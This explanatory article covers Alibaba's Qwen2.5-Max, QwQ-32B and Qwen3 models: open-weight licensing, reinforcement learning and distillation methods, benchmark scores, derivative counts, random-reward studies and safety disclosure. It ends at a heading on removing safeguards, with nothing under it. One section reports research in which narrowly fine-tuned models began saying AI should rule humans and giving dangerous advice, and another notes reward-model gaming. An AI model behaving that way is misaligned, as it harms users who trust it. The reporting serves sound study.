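# Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 (January to May 2025) and the US Debate over Chinese Open-Weight Models

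## What Alibaba released, and which models were open

Qwen is a family of large language models (programs that produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time) from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Between late January and late April 2025, Alibaba added Qwen2.5-Max, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 to the family. All three followed DeepSeek-R1, which another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had put online in January for anyone to download. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had upstaged OpenAI with a model that, by DeepSeek's own account, cost only a few million dollars to build, and that Chinese companies followed with a rush of cheap AI services. OpenAI said it too would release a more "open" reasoning model.

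### Open weights, open source and API access

A trained language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if its training data and code stay private. A person who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can alter it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). The developer cannot take the copy back. When a model is offered through an API (application programming interface), the user's software sends a question to the developer's servers and gets an answer, but the weights stay on those servers. The developer sees the traffic and can change or withdraw the model at any time.

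In the strict sense, an open-source model comes with its weights and also the data and code outsiders need to rebuild it, or at least to find out what went into it. Alibaba uses the term loosely. It announced QwQ-32B as an "open-source" model, but the Qwen team, the group inside the company that built it, more accurately called it "open-weight" in its own post. NVIDIA's reference page for developers, *qwen / qwq-32b*, lists the model's training dataset as "Unknown". The *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report* describes a model that an outside team made by training QwQ-32B further, and released with all of the team's own code and data. Nobody can fully trace what went into INTELLECT-2, however, because it was built on QwQ-32B.

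Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B and Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Many other developers later used these permissions. Qwen2.5-Max had no such licence because Alibaba did not release its weights.

### Qwen2.5-Max and the promise to open it

Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year. It had released its other Qwen models openly but kept this one closed, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted at the time. Tom's Guide's *Alibaba announces Qwen 2.5-Max to fight DeepSeek* incorrectly described the model as open-source. Developers could use it through an API on Alibaba Cloud, and everyone else could use it through Qwen Chat, a chatbot site similar to ChatGPT.

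Qwen2.5-Max is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Its network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Because each token uses only some of the parameters, a very large model takes less computation to run. The Qwen team said it pre-trained the model on over 20 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on curated examples and on human preferences between answers. It did not disclose the number of parameters. Its launch post compares the model with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, but not with R1. The team reported higher scores than V3's on Arena-Hard, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, and described its results on some other tests as "competitive".

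Outsiders could check such claims by querying the model through its API, but they could not study the weights or keep a copy. Alibaba Cloud soon advertised the model's ranking in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing systems. In *Request to Release Qwen2.5-Max as Open Source Model*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named quantflex asked the team to publish the weights, worrying that keeping them closed would limit adoption and research.

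On 24 February, according to the tweet reproduced by TestingCatalog, Alibaba previewed QwQ-Max, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max. In the accompanying post, the Qwen team announced that it would soon open-source both models under the Apache 2.0 licence. The preview model wrote the post, but it seems unlikely to have invented the promise. The post also includes the model's working, which lists open-sourcing under Apache 2.0 among the instructions it had received, and The Standard's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* reported the plan as the team's own.

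The post had also named QwQ-32B as a smaller model to follow, and Alibaba released it within nine days. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen2.5-Max. In August 2026, about eighteen months later, it released the weights of a much later model, Qwen3.8-Max, which The Batch's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* called the first Max-tier model that anyone could download. Arkolith's *Qwen3.8-Max Puts Open Weights on a Clock* found the same statement in the Qwen team's release note. This release did not match the promised terms either. The downloadable version handles only text, and Alibaba's custom licence requires attribution from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

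### QwQ-32B: training on answers that a program can check

QwQ-32B appeared on 5 March 2025, when Willison (2025), a software developer, linked to it on his blog. It has 32.5 billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen team's main claim was that the two performed comparably. R1 is an MoE model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while QwQ-32B is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for each token. The two therefore do a roughly similar amount of arithmetic per token, but QwQ-32B needs much less memory. Willison listed compressed versions of QwQ-32B ranging from 17.2 to 34.8 gigabytes, which a well-equipped home computer can hold. R1 at the same degree of compression would take up about twenty times as much.

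The team credited the result to reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. The team said the process began from a "cold-start checkpoint" and had two stages. The first covered only mathematics and programming. A verifier checked whether the model's final solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and a server ran its code against tests prepared in advance. The reward depended only on these results, with no partial credit for promising steps.

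Developers more commonly score answers with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. However, the model in training can drift towards answers that score well without being right. A program that compares answers or runs tests is much less prone to this problem, but it works only where a clear right answer exists. The team therefore needed a second, shorter stage to train the model to follow instructions, use software tools and match human preferences. This stage used a general reward model alongside some rule-based checks. The team reported gains in all three areas and no significant loss in mathematics or code.

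Alibaba's post only partly explains how QwQ-32B was trained. It does not name the model the team started from, and onekq, who keeps a leaderboard of coding models on Hugging Face, publicly asked what had gone into QwQ-32B and why it worked so well. The Batch, in *Compact Reasoning*, identified the starting point as Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier open-weight model. It also wrote that the team had skipped preliminary fine-tuning, but this seems to conflict with the post's term "cold-start checkpoint", which in Alibaba's later work means a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The team's own description deserves more trust, though it does not say where those worked solutions came from.

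There is also some doubt about how much the RL itself contributed. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports an experiment by graduate students at the University of Washington, who trained Qwen2.5 models with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, still rose by 15 to 20 points or more. The effect was strongest in versions that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics, and the students did not test QwQ-32B. But if random rewards can raise scores this much, part of the skill was probably in the Qwen2.5 models before RL, and RL brought it out.

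*Compact Reasoning* gives QwQ-32B 79.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and R1 79.8. R1 led 65.9 to 63.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and QwQ-32B led 73.1 to 71.6 on LiveBench, which covers a mix of tasks. The strongest evidence against the word "comparable" is in Alibaba's own *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), published two months later, which lists scores for both models on a wider range of tests. In mathematics the gap stayed below one point. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B scored 65.6 and R1 71.5, and on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, the scores were 69.7 and 82.7. QwQ-32B matched R1 on the kinds of problem its training had rewarded, but fell behind where the questions depend more on stored facts. The *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report* claims only that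 QwQ-32B was the best reasoning model of about its size. By Alibaba's figures, that stopped being true in April, when the company released Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size that beat QwQ-32B on 17 of 23 tests.

### Qwen3: eight models and their pre-training

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 in China (28 April in the United States). Alibaba (2025) listed eight models. Six are dense, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are MoE models, whose names give their total and active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. Both MoE models have 128 experts in every layer and send each token to eight of them. All eight Qwen3 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence.

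The Qwen team described Qwen3's training data in more detail than it had for earlier releases, but still did not publish the data. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Qwen3's pre-training covered about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5's. Older Qwen models supplied part of the text. One extracted text from PDF documents, another cleaned up the result, and others wrote textbooks, exercises and code. The Qwen3 models trained first on more than 30 trillion tokens of general material, then on about 5 trillion tokens richer in science, code and reasoning, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents, which extended the length of text they could handle from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

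A model that has been through only this phase is called a base model, and developers who want to train a system their own way often prefer to start from one. Alibaba's own documents do not make clear whether it published every base version of Qwen3. The Qwen team's launch post offers the finished models "along with their pre-trained counterparts" but names only one of these counterparts, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The technical report gives test scores for the base versions of all eight models, including the 32-billion-parameter model and the flagship, so those versions existed, but the scores do not show whether anyone outside Alibaba could download them.

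### The four stages of post-training

The flagship and Qwen3-32B then went through four more stages. The first, the cold start, gave them a pattern of reasoning to imitate. The team collected problems with known answers in mathematics, code, logic and science, and used an older Qwen model to throw out any that were hard to verify or that it could solve without step-by-step working. QwQ-32B then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded those that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, and fine-tuned the new models on a small selection of the rest. It kept this stage short to leave room for improvement in the next.

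Next came RL on 3,995 problems, each paired with a checker. The team used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a whole group of answers to one problem and the training compares them with each other. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 out of 16 right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This helps explain two of the team's criteria for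 choosing problems, that they be as hard as possible but still learnable for the model at that point.

Over 170 steps of this training, the flagship's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1, averaged over 64 attempts at each of the exam's 30 questions. That is equivalent to four or five more correct answers. Such a large gain from fewer than four thousand problems fits the suspicion that RL mostly draws out abilities the model already learned in pre-training.

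The third stage, "thinking mode fusion", taught the models to also answer without reasoning first. Until then, a developer who wanted both quick replies and long reasoning had to run two models. The team fine-tuned on examples with and without reasoning, and added switches, "/think" and "/no_think", that a user can type into a message. The fourth stage was RL again, across more than twenty kinds of task, such as following instructions, keeping to a format and calling software tools. Rules scored some of the answers, an older Qwen model compared others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest.

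Yang and colleagues reported that over these last two stages, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, but rose from 63.3 to 85.5 on an in-house test of tool use. They suspected that the broader training had weakened the models on the hardest problems, and accepted this for the sake of versatility.

### How a thinking budget works

A by-product of the third stage is the "thinking budget", a cap on the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. If a user sets the cap at 4,000 tokens and asks a question on which the model would otherwise use 12,000, the software stops the reasoning at 4,000, possibly in the middle of a calculation. It then inserts a fixed sentence to the effect that time is short and the model must answer directly from its thinking so far, followed by a marker that closes the reasoning. The model continues from this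 text. Because an answer normally follows such a marker, the model writes one, using whatever it has worked out so far.

The team did not train the models to answer when their reasoning was cut short. It says this ability emerged because the models had learned to answer both with full reasoning and with none, and partial reasoning falls between the two. On four tests in mathematics, code and science, the flagship's scores rose smoothly as the reasoning budget grew. On AIME 2024, it scored 40.1 with reasoning switched off and 85.7 with it on. Developers who pay per token can therefore use the budget to trade accuracy against cost.

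### Distilling the smaller models

The team made the other six models by distillation instead of putting them through the four stages. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Qwen3-32B and the flagship were the teachers. The smaller model, the student, first learned from answers that a teacher had written in both modes. The student then wrote its own answers, and at each token the training moved the probabilities it gave to every possible next token towards the teacher's. It did this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The student therefore got feedback at every token, whereas RL gives one score for a whole answer, which probably accounts for much of the difference in efficiency.

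Yang and colleagues measured that difference on the 8-billion-parameter model, starting both methods from the same half-trained version. RL took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one processor working for an hour) and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6. Distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and raised it to 74.4. The share of questions the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0 per cent after RL but rose to 93.3 per cent after distillation, so the distilled model could solve some questions it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. The experiment covered only mathematics and code. The figure of a tenth also leaves out the GPU hours used to train the teacher models, so it applies to a company that already has a strong model and wants smaller ones.

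### Qwen3's scores in 2025

The Batch, in *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, wrote that the new family might end R1's four-month reign as the top open-weight model. Yang and colleagues reported that the flagship beat R1 on 17 of 23 tests, with about a third of the total parameters. A selection of their figures, with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison:

| Test | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
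|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.7 | 79.8 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.5 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 70.7 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 71.1 | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 78.7 | 82.7 | 85.1 |

Qwen3 clearly leads R1 in mathematics and programming. Its lead is widest on the 2025 AIME, which is a more reliable test than the 2024 AIME because the 2024 questions had been online for more than a year. The two models are level on science and general knowledge, and R1 is ahead on regional knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats both on every row except programming, so "state of the art" was a fair description of Qwen3 only among open-weight models. Alibaba measured its own model, and these results include no safety tests. But because the weights were public, anyone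 who doubted the numbers could download the model and repeat the tests.

Alibaba has since replaced all of these models. Its flagship of November 2026 is Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) describes a much smaller related model, released in December under Apache 2.0.

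## Models that others built on Qwen

Developers make derivative models by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or further training an existing open-weight model. INTELLECT-2, which an outside team built on QwQ-32B, is an example. Developers usually publish their derivatives on Hugging Face, and by 2026 they had published more derivatives of Qwen than of any other model family. These range from serious research models to copies that a script can produce in minutes.

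### How developers make derivatives

A developer might fine-tune Qwen on good customer-service replies. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the user loads alongside them. Distillation into Qwen is fine-tuning on examples that another model generates. The resulting model starts from Qwen's weights and gains some of the other model's abilities.

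A developer can merge two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model without any training by averaging their weights, so that a weight of 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other becomes 0.4. Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, QwQ-32B takes up about 65 gigabytes, and at four bits about a quarter of that. The compressed copy is easier to run but has no new abilities.

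Hugging Face identifies derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, so a raw count gives every derivative equal weight. An August 2026 listing of Hugging Face models, for example, includes an adapter with zero downloads for a small Qwen2.5 model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of a report by the site, reports 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely developers use open models, Lambert and Brand (2026) excluded such copies and any derivative with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

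### The counts, and who made them

At the launch of Qwen3 in April 2025, Alibaba Cloud (2025) claimed more than 300 million downloads for the Qwen family and more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. By November, the World Internet Conference (2025) had reported 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivatives. In August 2026, Alibaba emailed a statement claiming 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, which Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

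Some coverage wrongly credited Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads to Hugging Face, which had published its *State of Open Models* report on 14 August. One example is *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba's download figure is nearly 50% higher, and its derivative figure is about double.

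Both download figures could be correct, because they cover different things. Hugging Face counted only downloads from its own site between January and July, whereas the 3 billion covers all platforms, as eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* pointed out. Alibaba runs its own platform, ModelScope. The period covered by the 3 billion is also unclear. Rai wrote that Qwen reached it "in the past six months", while eWeek called it cumulative.

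In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba had claimed 100,000 eleven months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower count. Alibaba probably used a looser definition of a derivative.

Qwen leads Meta's Llama, the family that most developers had built on before it, by every one of these measures:

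| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, September 2025 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Total downloads, March 2026 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads, January to July 2026 | 2,045 million | 227 million (all Meta models) | Hugging Face, in eWeek |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% | Lambert and Brand |
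| All derivatives, August 2026 | 151,448 | about 32,000 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research |

Lambert and Brand's totals are much lower than Hugging Face's because they followed only about 1,500 mainstream language models and filtered out unexplained spikes in the older data. They put the combined downloads of all Chinese models at 97 million in March 2025, a month before Alibaba claimed 300 million for Qwen alone. The size of Qwen's lead therefore depends heavily on the source and the period covered. AI World, for instance, found 750 million downloads of small Qwen2.5 models in 2025 and 500 million of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, a much narrower gap than in Hugging Face's 2026 figures.

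None of these numbers measures users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A company whose automated tests fetch a small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day. Another might download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. Automated traffic inflates the figures for small models most, and Qwen has many small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

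OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, offers a more direct measure in the amount of text processed. In January 2026 DeepSeek led the developers of open models on OpenRouter, with a 31.1 per cent share. But the data cover only the ten most popular open models each month, which puts a family with many sizes, like Qwen, at a disadvantage.

### Why developers chose Qwen

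The AI Wire lists three reasons from Hugging Face's report: frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. Size matters because models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. DeepSeek's main models are far too large for most people to run. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, so a developer could start with a small model on a laptop and later move to a large one in the same family on a server. TheCUBE Research also noted this advantage.

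The Apache 2.0 licence made it simpler to use Qwen in a product, as Airbnb did. Meta's licence for Llama has conditions that Apache 2.0 does not. Language coverage also helped. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and dialects, and companies in Japan and elsewhere adapted Qwen models for their own markets. TechBriefly (2025) quotes a review of the year's open models that singled out "multilinguality" as a reason for choosing Qwen.

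These explanations are plausible, but they come from analysts looking at download figures, not from surveys of developers. Lambert and Brand found that the rise in derivatives began with Qwen2.5, in September 2024, and continued with Qwen3. All three research projects below started from Qwen2.5 models.

### DeepSeek's models with two parents

DeepSeek itself made some of the most popular Qwen derivatives. In January 2025 it released six smaller models alongside R1, four built on Qwen2.5 and two on Llama. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 and did not train them with RL. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) lists the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version. That model got 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, against 79.8 for R1 and 26.7 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat model of the same size. On GPQA-Diamond it got 62.1, against 71.5 for R1 and 49.0 for Alibaba's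 model. Fine-tuning on R1's examples alone had given a model about one twentieth the size most of R1's mathematical ability.

At the end of May, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on reasoning from an updated R1. DeepSeek reported that the new model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, beat Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by ten points on AIME 2024. Alibaba had also made its version by distillation, but from larger Qwen3 models.

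Each of these Qwen-based models combines starting weights from Alibaba with examples from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies. Many people used copies from third parties. Unsloth, an American company, made a compressed copy of the May model that has about 2.4 million downloads in Hugging Face records from January 2026. A user named bartowski uploaded a compressed copy of the 32-billion-parameter model on the day of R1's release, and it had 3.5 million downloads by October 2025, also according to Hugging Face records.

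### s1: a reasoning model from 1,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues, a team centred on Stanford University, wanted to know how little training it takes to make a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used one of Google's Gemini models to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest, covering 50 subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours.

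The team also controlled how long the model reasoned. To stop it early, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, much as Qwen3's thinking budget later did. If the model produced that marker and they wanted it to continue, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait". The model then often checked its work and corrected a mistake.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1, fine-tuned only | s1 with added "Wait" | DeepSeek's 32B distillation |
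|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |

On the 30 questions of the AIME, this amounts to 8 correct answers before fine-tuning, 15 after it and 17 with the extra reasoning. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000. Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 worked answers were correct, so they can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. More likely they taught it to work at length, using mathematical ability that Qwen2.5 already had. The s1 method therefore needs little computation only if the developer can start from a model as strong as Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already used far more computation to train.

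### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models included Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Qwen model for programmers, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should rule over humans or giving dangerous advice. GPT-4o did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, and the Qwen model did it less often.

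The team also ran a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on those examples did not show the broad change, so the insecure code alone cannot explain it. The change seems to depend on the assistant in the original examples harming someone who trusted it.

Later researchers got similar results without training on code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. The models answered 168 questions outside those subjects eight times each, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of their answers were misaligned.

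Open weights are useful for this research because outsiders can examine what fine-tuning changed inside the network. The same results should concern anyone who uses a derivative, because a test of Alibaba's original model does not show how a fine-tuned version will behave, even if its developer only meant to teach it one narrow skill.

### Random rewards and the cost of relying on one family

Qwen's popularity among researchers created a problem of its own. Many studies of RL used only Qwen models, and some of their results turned out not to hold for others. The clearest evidence is the University of Washington experiment with random rewards, which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, the method Alibaba also used for Qwen3. Before training it solved 49.4 per cent of the problems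 in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They then repeated the training with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

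Llama and OLMo, an American family with public training data, mostly improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the models were trained. On that test, the rewards other than correctness changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suspected that training had brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its working in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, against 28.0 per cent of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6 per cent of its answers. The team also made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training, and its score rose by 15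 points. Llama and OLMo scored worse when given the same opening sentence.

Good and bad answers are equally likely to earn a random reward, but such a reward can still push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attributed this to a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. If a token had probability *p* before an update, clipping limits how far training can move it outside a band from (1 − ε)*p* to (1 + ε)*p*. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and the limit acts on both increases and decreases. For a token at 0.85, the upper edge would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit acts only against decreases. On average, random rewards therefore make likely tokens even more likely. When the team switched clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared. They made clipping their main explanation in the revised abstract of February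 2026.

Another explanation, proposed by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it memorised from test problems in its training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than either model, the rate was zero for both.

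To check, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, and random ones made training unstable. The memorisation test is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this contamination caused the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. The team found similar memorisation in Qwen3. These findings cast some doubt on the AIME 2024 gains of s1 and DeepSeek's distillations, which started from Qwen2.5 models. The s1 team had removed test questions from its own examples but could not remove any from Qwen's pre-training data.

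Other researchers disputed both explanations. Chen and colleagues argued in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) that random rewards can help even without contamination. They reasoned that a strong model already gives mostly good answers, so random rewards harm it less than they would a weak one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that trained two versions of OLMo-2, from just before and just after a change in its training data, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The outcomes differed, so Chen and colleagues' account, which depends on the quality of a model's answers, cannot be the full explanation.

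Part of the gain may not have been real improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that papers of this kind had underestimated what the models could do before training. Wu and colleagues found the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored much better when they left out the standard chat formatting. Much of the apparent learning was the model adapting to the format of the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that the question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings.

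Whatever the cause, a training method that works on Qwen may not work on other models. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, one that learns from a single example and one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did nothing for other model families. A researcher who had tested only Qwen could not have noticed this, and the team recommended testing new methods on several families.

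## Safety testing and political censorship

Alibaba published detailed scores for Qwen3 in mathematics, programming and science, but almost nothing about its safety. A safety test can measure which dangerous tasks a model is able to do, such as breaking into a computer system, or whether it refuses harmful requests. Political censorship is a separate matter, since a model that will not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may still help a user write malware.

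### What Alibaba disclosed

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* groups five tests under "alignment", a word that safety researchers use for making a model behave as people intend. Alibaba's tests measure something narrower. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, Arena-Hard and AlignBench estimate which answers people would prefer, and the other two score writing. A model could do well on all five and still comply with every harmful request. The last stage of RL aimed to improve five broad abilities, which did not include refusing harmful requests. The report mentions safety only as one of the labels that Alibaba's researchers attached to the pre-training text, alongside educational value and subject. They used the labels to help filter the text, but the report does not explain what they removed.

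Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from December 2025, is part of an index of how much AI companies disclose. Qwen3 scored zero on all twelve items about risk and release. The reviewers found no list of the risks Alibaba had considered, no results of risk tests, no outside tester, no description of safeguards and no threshold at which Alibaba would hold a model back. The scores reflect disclosure, so Alibaba may have run safety tests that it did not report. On several items, a company can earn the point by admitting that it does nothing. One of the twelve, on preventing theft of the weights, hardly matters for a model that anyone can download.

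### Outside tests of what the models can do

In June 2025 METR, an American non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, published a test of four DeepSeek and two Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, mainly in software engineering and AI research, and added results from a set of much shorter tasks. It used these results to estimate each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

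The newest Qwen model in the test, Qwen2.5-72B, had a time horizon of 5.2 minutes, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023. DeepSeek-R1 reached 26.9 minutes and OpenAI's o3 reached 92. These estimates are rough. METR's range is 2 to 11 minutes for Qwen2.5-72B and 14 to 51 for R1. METR spent only about one working day per model trying to improve its performance. It also had to limit the number of tokens Qwen2.5-72B could use because the API was unreliable, and it expected that model to do better with a higher limit.

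METR did not test QwQ-32B or Qwen3, and its figure for Qwen2.5-72B is a poor guide to either. Both are reasoning models, and Alibaba reported that Qwen3-32B scored more than four times as high as Qwen2.5-72B on AIME 2024. AIME tests mathematics rather than long software tasks, but Qwen3's time horizon was probably longer than five minutes.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. On 30 September 2025 it issued an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four reference models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation* (2025). NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

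CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi solved 40.0 per cent of the hacking exercises in a test called Cybench, compared with 16.7 per cent for R1, 35.5 per cent for R1's May 2025 update and 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI gave no capability scores for any Qwen model. R1's score is only a loose guide to its rivals QwQ-32B and Qwen3, which CAISI did not test on Cybench.

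CAISI continued testing Chinese models in 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, so the earlier finding that DeepSeek lagged on cost no longer held in that comparison. NIST news items also cover GLM models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. CAISI seems to have published no report devoted to Qwen, despite its popularity with developers.

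CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested Qwen models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarises results from July 2025 for 15 models, nine of them Qwen. The tests seem to have focused on how safely the models handle coding tasks. CAICT rated one model "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. At least five of the nine Qwen models must have rated medium or high, because only four models did better. CAICT withheld most of the names, so the results are of little use to anyone choosing a model.

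### Why safeguards on open weights can be removed

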